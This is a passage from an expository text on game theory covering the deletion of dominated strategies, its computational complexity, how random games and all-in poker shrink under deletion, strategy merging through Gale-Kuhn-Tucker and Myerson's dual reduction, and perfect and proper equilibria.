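| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we delete T first, R weakly dominates L, because player 2 gets 1 from either column against M and does better with R against B. Deleting L then leaves M and B against R, where the payoffs are (2, 1). If we delete B first, L weakly dominates R, because player 2 does better with L against T. Deleting R then leaves payoffs of (1, 1).

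Both results are equilibria of the original game, but each order of deletion loses other equilibria. M forms an equilibrium with any mixture of L and R, so player 1's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 1 to 2. Each order keeps only one end of that range. Pauly describes a rule that avoids choosing an order by deleting all currently dominated strategies at once. Here it deletes T and B together and then stops, leaving player 1 with M and player 2 with both L and R.

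Deleting a weakly dominated strategy from a two-player zero-sum game doesn't change the value, because every equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. But it can remove optimal strategies, as Kuhn recognized. For example, the game with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) has value 0, because both rows guarantee player 1 at least 0 and player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by choosing the first column. Both rows are therefore optimal, but the second weakly dominates the first, so deleting the first row removes an optimal strategy.

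*Mistakes in Games* (Ganzfried, 2019) gives an example where the lost strategy is a mixture. It adds a fourth option, Q, to rock-paper-scissors. Q gives player 1 the same payoff as rock against rock, paper and scissors, and one less than rock against player 2's Q, so rock weakly dominates it. Yet mixing paper, scissors and Q equally guarantees player 1 the game's value of 0, just as mixing rock, paper and scissors equally does, and deleting Q removes that first mixture from the game.

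Order matters much less in zero-sum games. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1990), in *On the order of eliminating dominated strategies*, prove that the reduced game of a zero-sum game is unique apart from differences such as duplicate strategies. For instance, in the game with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), deleting the second column first leaves two identical rows, while deleting the first row first leaves only one.

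### What deletion costs to compute

Strictly dominated strategies can be deleted quickly. The obvious method compares every pair of strategies, deletes a dominated one and starts again, so its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of strategies. *A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games* (Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1988) reduces this to the third power for domination by single strategies. For each pair of rows, its method counts the columns that stop one row from dominating the other, and it does the same for pairs of columns. When a count reaches zero, the method deletes the dominated strategy and subtracts its contribution from the other player's counts instead of recomputing them. With 1,000 strategies on each side, this cuts the work by a factor of roughly 2,000.

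Extra processors would probably not speed this up much. Knuth and colleagues prove that the problem is P-complete, which is strong evidence that its steps have to happen one after another, as in Anstee's game, where c5 could be deleted only after r4, and r4 only after c1 and c3. Their proof builds a payoff table that imitates a logic circuit, so that a row can be deleted exactly when the corresponding gate outputs "true".

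The paper also contains mistakes that Pauly corrects. Knuth and colleagues allow deleting a strategy when another is exactly as good, and they state that the order of deletion affects only how the rows and columns of the final game are arranged. Pauly's counterexample has one row and two columns. Player 2 gets 0 in both columns, so either can be deleted, but player 1 gets 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the final game depends on which is deleted. Part of the proof of P-completeness is also wrong, but the result is true. Pauly proves it for strict dominance too, even in games with only three different payoffs.

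Under weak dominance, deciding whether some order of deletion leaves each player with a single strategy is NP-complete. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel study this problem in *The complexity of eliminating dominated strategies*. Conitzer and Sandholm show that it is NP-complete even with two players and payoffs of only 0 and 1, and that the same holds for deciding whether some order deletes a given strategy.

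The proof turns a logical formula into a game. For each variable in the formula, player 1 has two strategies that might be deleted. One can be deleted only if a certain column has been deleted while a second column remains, and the other only if the second column has been deleted while the first remains. At most one of the two strategies can therefore be deleted, and the choice between them amounts to setting the variable to true or false. The strategy in question can be deleted at the end only if these choices make the whole formula true.

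Zero-sum games are easier in some respects. In *On the Complexity of Iterated Weak Dominance in Constant-Sum Games*, Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2010) study games whose payoffs always add up to the same total, which can be treated as zero-sum. They find a fast method for deciding whether a given strategy can be deleted in some order of deletion. But deciding whether some order leads to a given smaller game is NP-complete, even if every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other.

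These hardness results matter to someone who wants to know every reduced game that deletion can end in. An analyst who needs just one equilibrium can quickly delete weakly dominated strategies in any order, then solve the remaining game.

### How much random games shrink

One way to measure how useful deletion is in general is to apply it to games with random payoffs. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, calculate how often repeated strict deletion solves such a game by leaving each player with a single strategy. The figures below cover only domination by single strategies, and allowing domination by mixtures can delete more.

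Suppose player 1 has two rows and player 2 has *n* columns, ranked from best to worst for player 2 against row 1. A column survives the first round exactly when it does better against row 2 than every column ranked above it. The column ranked *k*-th survives with probability 1/*k*, because each of the top *k* columns is equally likely to be the best of them against row 2. The expected number of survivors is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is close to ln *n* + 0.58. On average, about five columns out of a hundred survive, and between seven and eight out of a thousand.

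For deletion to go further, player 1 must prefer the same row in every surviving column, and each column is a fair coin toss. The column in place *k* survives with probability 1/*k*, and if it does, it halves the chance that one particular row wins everywhere. On average it multiplies that chance by 1 − 1/(2*k*). Whether one column survives is independent of whether another does, so we can multiply these factors together. Either row could be the winner, which doubles the result:

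2 × (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/6) × … × (1 − 1/(2*n*))

This is close to 2/√(π*n*), the rate that Alon and colleagues report. Deletion solves about 35% of games with 10 columns, 11% with 100 and under 4% with 1,000. So when one player has far more strategies than the other, deletion rarely solves the game but still removes nearly all of that player's strategies.

This benefit disappears quickly as the short side grows. One column beats another against all *m* rows with probability 1/2^*m*, so the chance that any of the other columns beats a given column against every row is at most (*n* − 1)/2^*m*. With 1,000 columns and 20 rows, that is less than one in a thousand. Alon and colleagues prove that almost all columns survive once the number of rows exceeds log₂ *n* by an amount that grows with *n*. When both players have the same number of strategies, seven or more, deletion solves fewer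 than 5% of games. In the games it does solve, the number of rounds grows rapidly with the number of strategies, which matters if players have to work through the rounds in their heads.

Games with random payoffs are a hard test for deletion because they lack the structure of real games. In poker, a stronger hand never does worse at the showdown, so a bet that is clearly right with one hand is often clearly right with stronger hands too.

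### Deleting moves instead of plans

Games played in turns usually have too many plans to test one by one. A player with 169 possible poker hands and two moves for each has 2 to the power 169 plans, or more than 10 to the power 50. Conitzer and Sandholm show that in games like this, where players have private information and then act once, deciding whether some single plan dominates a given one is NP-complete. Deciding whether a mixture of plans dominates it is easy, because a linear program can choose the probabilities separately for each hand.

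Deleting a dominated plan may not shrink the game at all, because each of its moves may also belong to a plan that isn't dominated. To shrink the game, we have to delete a single move at a single information set, which is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, such as all the positions in which the player holds a pair of nines and the opponent has just bet.

In *Mistakes in Games*, Ganzfried used a strict definition, under which a move is dominated only if every possible ending after it is worse for the player than every possible ending after some alternative. This works well in Kuhn's three-card poker, where deleting calls with a 1 and folds with a 3 makes betting with a 2 dominated too. With four or more cards, only moves with the best and worst cards can be deleted, and deleting them makes no other moves dominated. Ganzfried concluded that dominated moves were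 essentially meaningless in most realistic games.

That conclusion depended on a definition that ignores averages. Suppose one move wins or loses 100 with equal chances and another always loses 50. The gamble is better by 50 on average, but it can lose 100, so neither move dominates the other under the old definition. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) instead compares average payoffs. A move is strictly dominated if the player could replace it with some mixture of the other moves in the same situation, change nothing else in the plan, and earn more on average whenever play can reach that situation. For weak dominance, the replacement must never earn less on average and must sometimes earn more.

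Ganzfried proves that every equilibrium of the game left after such deletions extends to an equilibrium of the original, for any number of players, provided no player forgets what they once knew. In the extended equilibrium, players can do anything in situations that the deletions made unreachable.

Equilibria can still disappear even when every deleted move is strictly dominated. Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent then either shares the market or starts a price war. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, sharing gives each of them 1 and a price war gives each of them −1, so a price war is strictly dominated once the firm has entered. But the original game has an equilibrium in which the firm stays out because the incumbent would respond to entry with a price war, and deleting the price war removes that equilibrium. Ganzfried's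 theorem on strict dominance allows for this, since it only rules out strictly dominated moves in situations that the equilibrium reaches.

Dominated moves are hard to find because the replacement has to do better against every plan the opponent has, and there may be exponentially many. Ganzfried's algorithm looks for the replacement mixture with the largest guaranteed gain, measured relative to the chance of reaching the situation. It describes the opponent by the probabilities of sequences of moves, and the number of sequences grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. Duality, a standard technique, then replaces the long list of conditions with a linear program of manageable size.

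The 2026 revision of the paper proves that this works for two players who forget nothing, in situations where the player to move has no later decisions, even if the opponent does. It remains open how hard it is to find dominated moves when the same player moves again later or when there are more than two players.

### How much poker shrinks

Ganzfried tests the method on a form of two-player Texas hold 'em in which players can only bet all their chips (go all-in) or fold. Players often use such strategies late in tournaments, when they have few chips compared with the compulsory bets. The 169 different starting hands consist of 13 pairs, 78 combinations of the same suit and 78 of different suits. Player 1 must put in 100 chips and player 2 must put in 200, called the big blind. Player 1 then goes all-in or folds. If player 1 goes all-in, player 2 calls or folds. Each player acts at most once,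 so the algorithm covers every decision.

The table gives the number of hands for which each player still has a real choice after deletion.

| Starting chips | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **8 big blinds** | 84 | 73 |
| **5 big blinds** | 45 | 40 |
| **4 big blinds** | 13 | 10 |
| **3 big blinds** | 2 | 1 |

The reduction is larger with fewer chips because player 2 can call profitably with a lower chance of winning. With 8 big blinds, player 2 must add 1,400 chips to compete for a pot of 3,200, so calling is profitable only if the hand wins more than about 44% of the time. With 3 big blinds, player 2 adds 400 to compete for 1,200 and needs to win only a third of the time, so far more hands are worth a call whatever player 1 does.

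With 5 big blinds, deletion takes four rounds. The first round shows that player 1 should go all-in with 108 hands, including every pair and every hand with an ace, king or queen. It can't yet rule out going all-in with a weak hand, because player 2 might fold everything. By the second round player 2 always calls with strong hands, so player 1 should fold hands such as an eight and a three of different suits. The last two rounds settle the choice for eight more of player 1's hands and six of player 2's.

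A linear program could solve all of these two-player games, so the deletions are not strictly necessary. They matter more with three players, because each player's average payoff then involves the product of the other two players' unknown probabilities, which linear programming can't handle. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) looks for exact equilibria of such games with a solver that can handle these products.

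With the dominated moves deleted, this method solved a three-player version of Kuhn's poker in under 3 seconds, whereas it had found no solution to the full game after 24 hours. Dominated moves can therefore make an exact equilibrium much harder to find, though this is a single small game in which the deletions were unusually effective, as they are in Kuhn's original.

### Strategies that no equilibrium uses

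Dominance does not find every strategy that players can do without. In the three-by-three game of the previous section, no equilibrium used r3 or c3, although neither was dominated. Ganzfried calls a strategy a mistake if it has probability zero in every equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, two linear programs can test whether a strategy is a mistake. The first finds the value of the game, and the second finds the highest probability that any optimal strategy gives to the strategy being tested. If that probability is zero, the strategy is a mistake. But the first program already solves the game, so looking for mistakes this way saves no work. In general two-player games, testing whether a strategy is a mistake is NP-hard.

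Deleting a mistake is also less safe than deleting a dominated strategy. It loses no equilibria, but it can create false ones, as in this zero-sum game:

| | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 0 | 1 |
| **r2** | 0 | −1 |

The value is 0, and player 2's only optimal strategy is c1, because any use of c2 would let player 1 gain by playing r1. So c2 is a mistake, although c1 does not dominate it. If we delete c2, the value stays at 0, but always playing r2 now looks safe for player 1, whereas in the original game player 2 would respond with c2 and win 1.

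## Can strategies be merged instead of deleted?

Merging strategies keeps them all in the game but fixes the proportions in which the player uses them. How much harm this does depends on those proportions and on how different the merged strategies are.

### Duplicate strategies

Two strategies are duplicates if they give every player the same payoffs whatever the others do. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies owns an old coin and a new one, and can show tails with either. The payoff table then has three rows, and the two for tails are identical. In equilibrium player 1 shows heads half the time and splits the other half between the two tails rows in any way, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. Merging those rows removes only the distinction between the coins and gives back ordinary Matching Pennies, whose single equilibrium corresponds to all of these. *Decomposition of games* treats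 duplicating a strategy, like making a positive affine change to payoffs, as a change that leaves a game strategically equivalent.

Duplicates can appear when we write a turn-based game as a table, because two plans may differ only in a situation that both of them prevent. In Kuhn's three-card poker, the first player decides whether to bet or pass, and whether to call or fold if they pass and the opponent bets. That makes four combinations per card. But a player who bets first never reaches the second decision, so the two combinations that start with a bet are duplicates. Merging them leaves three ways to play each card and cuts the first player's plans from 64 to 27.

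We can also drop a strategy if some mixture of the others gives every player the same payoffs. Vermeulen and Jansen (1997), in *The reduced form of a game*, prove that removing all such redundant strategies always leads to the same game, and they give an algorithm for finding it. An equilibrium is robust if it survives small changes in payoffs. The larger game allows more kinds of change, since the payoffs of two duplicate strategies could become different, but *Polytope-form games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-Form Games* (2022) proves that the smaller game is enough to determine which equilibria are robust.

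Duplicates do matter in models where players choose at random. A beginner who picks uniformly at random among the four combinations in Kuhn's game bets at once half the time. If we merge the duplicates first, that falls to a third of the time.

### Replacing several strategies with one mixture

In *Reductions of Game Matrices* (1950), David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker studied how to merge non-duplicate strategies in two-player zero-sum games. Their elementary reduction replaces a set of player 1's strategies with one new strategy, which picks a member of the set at random according to a probability distribution *p*. The new strategy's payoff in each column is the average of the members' payoffs, weighted by *p*.

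In Matching Pennies, the fair-coin merger from earlier, with *p* = (1/2, 1/2), keeps the value at 0. With *p* = (2/3, 1/3), the merged strategy earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 when player 2 shows heads and −1/3 when player 2 shows tails. Player 2 then always shows tails, and the value drops to −1/3.

Gale, Kuhn and Tucker proved that the reduced game's value never exceeds the original's, and that player 1's optimal strategies in the reduced game all map back to optimal strategies of the original exactly when the two values are equal. Both results hold because a strategy of the reduced game earns the same in every column as its counterpart in the original, so the two strategies guarantee the same amount. Player 1 can therefore always guarantee the reduced value in the original game, but this is the best possible guarantee only if the two values are equal.

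The theorem's guarantee covers only the player whose strategies we merge. The fair-coin merger keeps the value, but it creates the false equilibrium described earlier, in which player 2 always shows heads.

Deletion is the special case in which *p* gives some members probability zero. In the three-by-three game from earlier, player 1's only optimal strategy uses r1 and r2 equally and never uses r3. Merging r1 and r3 with *p* = (1, 0) deletes r3 and keeps the value at 0. Merging them with *p* = (1/2, 1/2) gives a row with payoffs 1.5, −2 and 4, and the value falls to −1/11.

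### Where the right proportions come from

Using this theorem requires knowing whether the values are equal, which normally means knowing the true value. Liu instead asks which proportions make them equal. If every optimal strategy uses the merged set, merging preserves the value only when *p* matches the proportions in which some optimal strategy uses that set.

To see why, suppose merging preserves the value. Then an optimal strategy of the reduced game maps back to an optimal strategy of the original, which by assumption uses the merged set. In the reduced game, player 1 can use that set only by playing the new strategy, which divides its probability in the proportions *p*, so *p* comes from an optimal strategy. Conversely, if *p* comes from an optimal strategy, player 1 can reproduce that strategy in the reduced game, so merging preserves the value.

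If some optimal strategy doesn't use the set, any *p* works, because player 1 can ignore the merged strategy. This covers strictly dominated strategies, which we could delete anyway.

Gale, Kuhn and Tucker already knew that an optimal strategy supplies suitable proportions for merging a set of strategies. Liu added that when every optimal strategy uses the set, only optimal strategies supply such proportions. Liu therefore doubts that the reduction is useful, since anyone who already knows an optimal strategy has no reason to shrink the game.

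The objection is weaker if an approximate answer is acceptable. Suppose an optimal strategy uses the merged set with total probability *w*, and we would have to move an amount *t* of the probability in *p* to match that strategy's proportions within the set. Let *R* be the largest difference between two merged strategies' payoffs in the same column. Correcting *p* changes the merged strategy's payoff in any column by at most *t* × *R*, so merging lowers the value by at most *w* × *t* × *R*. In Matching Pennies with *p* = (2/3, 1/3), *w* = 1, *t* = 1/6 and *R* = 2, so the bound is 1/3, exactly the drop we found.

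Since *w* and *t* are at most 1, the loss is at most *R*, which the analyst can read off the payoff table without solving the game. Merging strategies with nearly equal payoffs, in any proportions, therefore causes at most a small error. Liu's objection matters when the merged strategies have very different payoffs.

### Merging both players' strategies in blocks

Gale, Kuhn and Tucker also describe a broader reduction that sorts both players' strategies into blocks and assigns a fixed mixture to each of player 1's blocks. For each pair of blocks, the reduced table lists the lowest average payoff that player 1's mixture earns against any one strategy in player 2's block. In effect, player 2 learns which block player 1 has chosen before picking a strategy within their own.

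That advantage can only hurt player 1, so the reduced game's value again never exceeds the original's. If the two values are equal, player 1's optimal strategies in the reduced game map back to optimal strategies in the original. The converse fails for this reduction, because a strategy may earn more in the original game than in the reduced one and so be optimal in the original even though the values differ.

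Gale, Kuhn and Tucker tried to show this with Matching Pennies. They kept player 1's strategies separate and put both of player 2's in one block, so that player 2 has the best reply to each row and both rows pay −1. Mixing half and half is optimal in this reduced game and in the original, although the reduced value is −1 and the true value is 0. Liu points out that always showing tails is also optimal in the reduced game, where every strategy is, but not in the original. A proper example needs every optimal strategy of the reduced game to map back to an optimal one. Liu shows that no game with two strategies per player can provide it, and offers this one:

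| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **r2** | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| **r3** | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| **r4** | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The blocks are r1 with r2, r3 with r4, c1 with c2, and c3 with c4. Player 1 mixes within each block in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3, which gives these averages:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2/3 r1 + 1/3 r2** | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
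| **2/3 r3 + 1/3 r4** | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Taking the lowest number in each block leaves 1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. This is Matching Pennies, which has value 0 and a half-and-half mixture as player 1's only optimal strategy. Mapping that mixture back to the original game gives r1 to r4 probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, which earn player 1 0.5 in every column. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.5 with the same probabilities, because swapping rows and columns leaves the table unchanged. The original game's value is therefore 0.5, and the mapped-back strategy is optimal even though the reduced game's value is 0.

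The reduced value is too low because player 2 can use c2 against the first mixture and c1 against the other, while in the original player 2 has to choose a column without knowing which mixture player 1 is using. An analyst can find what the mapped-back strategy actually guarantees by checking it against the four original columns. An analyst can also find an upper limit by restricting player 2 to fixed mixtures and letting player 1 choose the best reply within each block. Here that gives a table with 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, whose value is 1, so the two small games together show that the true value is between 0 and 1. Other proportions and blocks can give different limits, but the true value always lies within them.

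Getting exact optimal strategies this way is harder than with the elementary reduction. Liu proves that all of player 1's optimal strategies in the reduced game map back to optimal strategies in the original only if the mixtures within the blocks come from an optimal strategy of the original. The Matching Pennies example shows that this isn't enough, because the blocks must also suit the game. Liu ends by asking whether any good reduction can avoid using the original's optimal strategies.

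### Dual reduction

*Dual Reduction and Elementary Games* (Myerson, 1995) had already given a partial answer, a way to find the proportions for merging strategies from the payoff table. It applies to games with any number of players, zero-sum or not.

The method starts from a mediator who privately recommends a strategy to each player, drawing the recommendations from a distribution the players know. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's recommendation independently.

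A deviation plan specifies, for each strategy the mediator might recommend, what the player does instead, possibly at random. In Matching Pennies, "when told heads, show tails, and when told tails, show heads" is a deviation plan.

A dual vector consists of one deviation plan for each player. For every combination of pure strategies the mediator could recommend, we calculate what each player would gain by following their own plan while all the others obey. These gains must add up to at least zero.

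Plans that always obey pass this test trivially, so the useful dual vectors are those in which some player sometimes disobeys. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains on average by following a plan. Since the players' total gain is at least zero, each player's gain must be exactly zero. No mediator can therefore give players a strict reason to obey instead of following their plans, so the strategies that a plan exchanges are candidates for merging.

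To build the reduced game, imagine each player applying their plan over and over:

- We delete strategies that the plan eventually leaves for good.
- We keep strategies that the plan never changes.
- The remaining strategies fall into groups within which the plan keeps moving. Each group becomes one new strategy, its stationary mixture, whose probabilities stay the same when the player applies the plan.

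Viossat, in *Properties and applications of dual reduction*, gives a small example, which is Matching Pennies with one unit added to every payoff:

| | x2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **y1** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Each player plans to do the opposite of whatever the mediator recommends. At the combination of x1 and x2, player 1 would lose 2 by switching and player 2 would gain 2, so the gains add up to zero, as they do at the other three combinations. Only a half-and-half mixture stays the same when a player swaps the two strategies, so each player is left with that mixture as a single strategy and gets a payoff of 1. This pair of mixtures is the original game's only equilibrium.

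Merging player 1's strategies alone fails the test, because player 2 would then have to obey and nothing would offset player 1's loss of 2 at x1 and x2. This is the careless merger that produced a false equilibrium earlier.

The proportions need not be equal. Myerson (2025), in *Dual Reduction of Bayesian Games*, revisits this example:

| | c2 | d2 |
|---|---|---|
| **c1** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 |
| **d1** | 4, 3 | 6, 1 |

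Player 1's plan always replaces c1 with d1, and replaces d1 with c1 40% of the time. Player 2's plan replaces c2 with d2 60% of the time and d2 with c2 80% of the time. At c1 and c2, player 1 loses 3 and player 2 gains 0.6 × 5 = 3. Gains and losses also cancel at the other combinations. If player 1's stationary mixture uses c1 with probability *x*, the probability of leaving c1 must equal the probability of returning to it, so *x* = 0.4(1 − *x*) and *x* = 2/7. The same calculation for player 2 gives c2 a probability of 4/7. These are the probabilities in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

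Rescaling payoffs can make a dual vector invalid, but adjusting the plans makes it valid again. If we halve player 1's payoffs in Viossat's example, the swapping plans fail at x1 and y2, where player 1 now gains only 1 and player 2 still loses 2. If player 2 swaps only half the time, the gain and loss cancel again, and the stationary mixture is still half and half. Viossat shows that positive affine changes to payoffs never alter the ways dual reduction can shrink a game.

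### Why it creates no false equilibria

Every equilibrium of a dual reduction is an equilibrium of the original game. The proof follows Myerson's slides *Dual Reduction and Elementary Games with Senders and Receivers* and uses the general test from earlier. Mergers always meet condition 1, so we only need to show condition 2, that each player has an option in the reduced game at least as good as any switch in the original.

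Consider one player, Ann, in an equilibrium of the reduced game. The others play stationary mixtures, so following their plans would not change how they play and would gain them nothing. Since the total gain is at least zero, Ann can't lose by following her plan, whatever strategy she starts from.

Now suppose Ann starts from a best reply in the original game. Her plan can't lower her payoff, and no other strategy can raise it, so the plan leads only to best replies, however often she applies it. Her best replies must therefore include a strategy that the reduced game keeps, or a whole group that it merges. Either way, the reduced game gives Ann a best reply, so condition 2 holds.

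The result also covers correlated equilibria, and it still holds if we reduce the game repeatedly.

### What it loses

Dual reduction can lose equilibria, partly because deleting weakly dominated strategies is a special case of it. If one player's plan replaces strategy *s* with *d* and everyone else obeys, the test requires only that *d* never does worse than *s*. Conversely, if a dual reduction removes a single strategy and changes nothing else, that strategy is weakly dominated or some mixture gives its owner the same payoffs.

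A loss of the latter kind can be expensive for the other player. Viossat gives this game:

| | x2 | y2 | z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **y1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Player 2 always gets 1 from x2, and would also average 1 by tossing a fair coin to choose between y2 and z2. The only nontrivial dual reduction deletes x2. But the original game has an equilibrium in which player 2 always plays x2 and player 1 tosses a coin. This equilibrium gives player 1 a certain payoff of 3, while in the reduced game player 1 can never get more than 2. The strategy x2 was not redundant in the earlier sense, because replacing it with the coin toss between y2 and z2 changes player 1's payoff.

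Strict correlated equilibria, including strict Nash equilibria, always survive. In a strict equilibrium, players would lose by disobeying any recommendation they might receive. A plan that changed one of these recommendations would cause a loss with no gain to offset it, so it could not be part of a dual vector.

Correlated equilibria without this property can disappear, even if both players prefer them. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 in a tie. A mediator can pick one of the six untied combinations at random, which gives each player an average of 1/2 and no reason to disobey. Dual reduction can merge each player's three strategies into an equal mixture, which gives each player an average of only 1/3.

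Myerson takes this as a sign that the mediator's equilibrium is in some sense imperfect. Players would gain by disobeying if the payoff for a tie were slightly above 0, but if it were slightly below 0, they would strictly prefer to obey and dual reduction could not shrink the game. A tiny change in payoffs can therefore turn a complete merger into no merger, so analysts should be wary of dual reduction when the payoffs are only estimates.

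### How far it shrinks a game

A game may have several dual reductions. Full dual reductions, which use every deviation that any dual vector allows, leave the fewest strategies. They always delete strategies that have probability zero in every correlated equilibrium, but they may keep weakly dominated ones, as in this example from Viossat:

| | x2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **y1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

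Here x1 weakly dominates y1. No correlated equilibrium uses y2, and player 1 gets 1 from either row when player 2 plays x2. A full dual reduction deletes y2 and merges x1 with y1 instead of deleting y1. The merger can use any proportions, and player 2's payoff equals the share given to x1, so it depends on which plan the analyst chooses.

Other games do not shrink at all. Myerson calls a game elementary if a mediator can give every player a strict reason to obey every possible recommendation. The two friends who want to meet are playing an elementary game, because the mediator can toss a coin and send both to the station or both to the café. Dual reduction keeps both meeting places and the mixed equilibrium. Repeated dual reduction turns any game into an elementary one, but the analyst may still have to choose among several equilibria.

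Merging is nearly all or nothing in two-player games. *Properties of Dual Reduction* (Viossat, 2003) proves that, apart from games with special coincidences in their payoffs, either the game is elementary, dual reduction only deletes strategies, or a full dual reduction leaves each player with a single strategy. This is because merged strategies must form an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies they combine. If player 1's merged strategy faced two separate groups of player 2's strategies, the same probabilities would have to solve two unrelated sets of equations.

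A merger that leaves a medium-sized game therefore needs ties, as in this example from the same work:

| | z2 | x2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z1** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **x1** | 0, −3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **y1** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each player can merge their x and y strategies in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3, which leaves two strategies a side:

| | z2 | Merged x2 and y2 |
|---|---|---|
| **z1** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
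| **Merged x1 and y1** | 0, −1 | 2/3, 2/3 |

The merger works because x1 and y1 both give player 1 exactly 0 against z2, and x2 and y2 both give player 2 exactly 0 against z1. If x1 gave player 1 0.01 instead of 0 against z2, the game would be elementary. Games with many ties, such as those that come from game trees, have more opportunities for partial mergers.

Finding a useful dual vector requires solving a linear program. With two players and 20 strategies each, the plans contain 800 unknown probabilities, one for each of 20 responses to each of 40 possible recommendations. The program has 400 conditions on the players' gains, one for every combination of strategies. It maximizes the total probability that the plans change a recommendation, and if the maximum is zero, the game is elementary.

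For non-zero-sum games, whose equilibria are hard to compute, this partly answers Liu. The analyst can do an easy calculation first, which may make the hard one smaller.

In zero-sum games, the objection stands. Viossat's 2008 version of *Properties and applications of dual reduction* shows that dual reduction keeps the value, and that optimal strategies give dual vectors. If both players plan to ignore the mediator and play an optimal strategy, player 1's new payoff is at least the value *v* and player 2's is at least −*v*. These add up to at least zero, which is the sum of the payoffs from obeying, so they pass the test. The reduced game then consists of those two optimal strategies.

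Any full dual reduction of a zero-sum game also leaves each player with one optimal strategy, so finding such a reduction amounts to solving the game. Solving the game directly is easier. With 20 strategies per player, the linear program for player 1's optimal strategy has 21 unknowns, compared with 800 for finding the reduction.

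## What can be lost even when every Nash equilibrium survives?

Deleting strictly dominated strategies neither creates nor removes a Nash equilibrium, but it can change the answers to other questions about the game. Strategies that are played in no equilibrium of the original game can still affect which of several equilibria a theorist selects, what happens when the game is repeated, and what happens when one player can make a binding promise before it starts.

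### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

Some Nash equilibria make sense only if nobody ever makes a mistake. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed ruling them out by supposing that players may make mistakes, as if their hands trembled, so that every strategy has at least a tiny probability of being played. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) defines a combination of strategies as a trembling-hand perfect, or perfect, equilibrium if there is at least one sequence of mixtures that all use every strategy, come ever closer to that combination, and always leave each player's equilibrium strategy a best reply to the others' mixtures.

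The next game adapts an example from Myerson, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, −2 |
| **r2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **r3** | −2, −1 | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Player 1 always gets −2 from row r3 and at least −1 from any other row, so r3 is strictly dominated. Column c3 is too, because the game is symmetric. The game has the same two Nash equilibria, (r1, c1) and (r2, c2), with or without r3 and c3.

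Without the dominated strategies r3 and c3, the second equilibrium, r2 with c2, is not perfect, because r1 earns more than r2 whenever player 2 plays c1 with positive probability. It is perfect in the full game. Suppose player 2 aims for c2 but plays c1 by mistake 1% of the time and c3 2% of the time. Then r1 earns 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 and r2 earns 0, so r2 is the best reply. The same trembles by player 1 make c2 the best reply for player 2, and both remain best replies as we shrink all the trembles in proportion.

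Lecture notes from KTH (2013), a technical university in Stockholm, use a version of the earlier market-entry game. The firm gets 1 by staying out. If it enters, each side gets 2 if the incumbent shares the market and 0 if it fights. Fighting is weakly dominated, so staying out for fear of a fight is not a perfect equilibrium. The notes then add an option in which the entrant "may shoot himself in the foot". This gives the entrant −4 whatever the incumbent does, and gives the incumbent 1 for fighting and 0 for sharing. If this blunder is more than twice as likely as ordinary entry, fighting is the incumbent's best reply. Adding an option that no sensible entrant would use therefore makes staying out for fear of a fight a perfect equilibrium.

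### Making costly mistakes rarer

In both examples the players make their worst mistake more often than a less harmful one. Myerson's proper equilibrium excludes such trembles. For a small number ε, whenever one strategy earns less than another, the player must use the worse strategy at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such mixtures as ε shrinks to zero. Every game has at least one, and every proper equilibrium is perfect.

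In the three-by-three game, c3 always earns less than c1. If player 2 plays c1 1% of the time and ε is 0.1, player 2 can play c3 at most 0.1% of the time. Row r1 then earns at least 0.009, more than r2, so player 1 can play r2 only by mistake. The only proper equilibrium is r1 with c1, whether or not the third strategies are in the game.

Proper equilibrium solves the problem in this game but not in general. In another of van Damme's examples, player 1 can leave with 2 units or enter a game in which both players want their choices to match but differ on which match they prefer.

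| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Enter and choose A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Enter and choose B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

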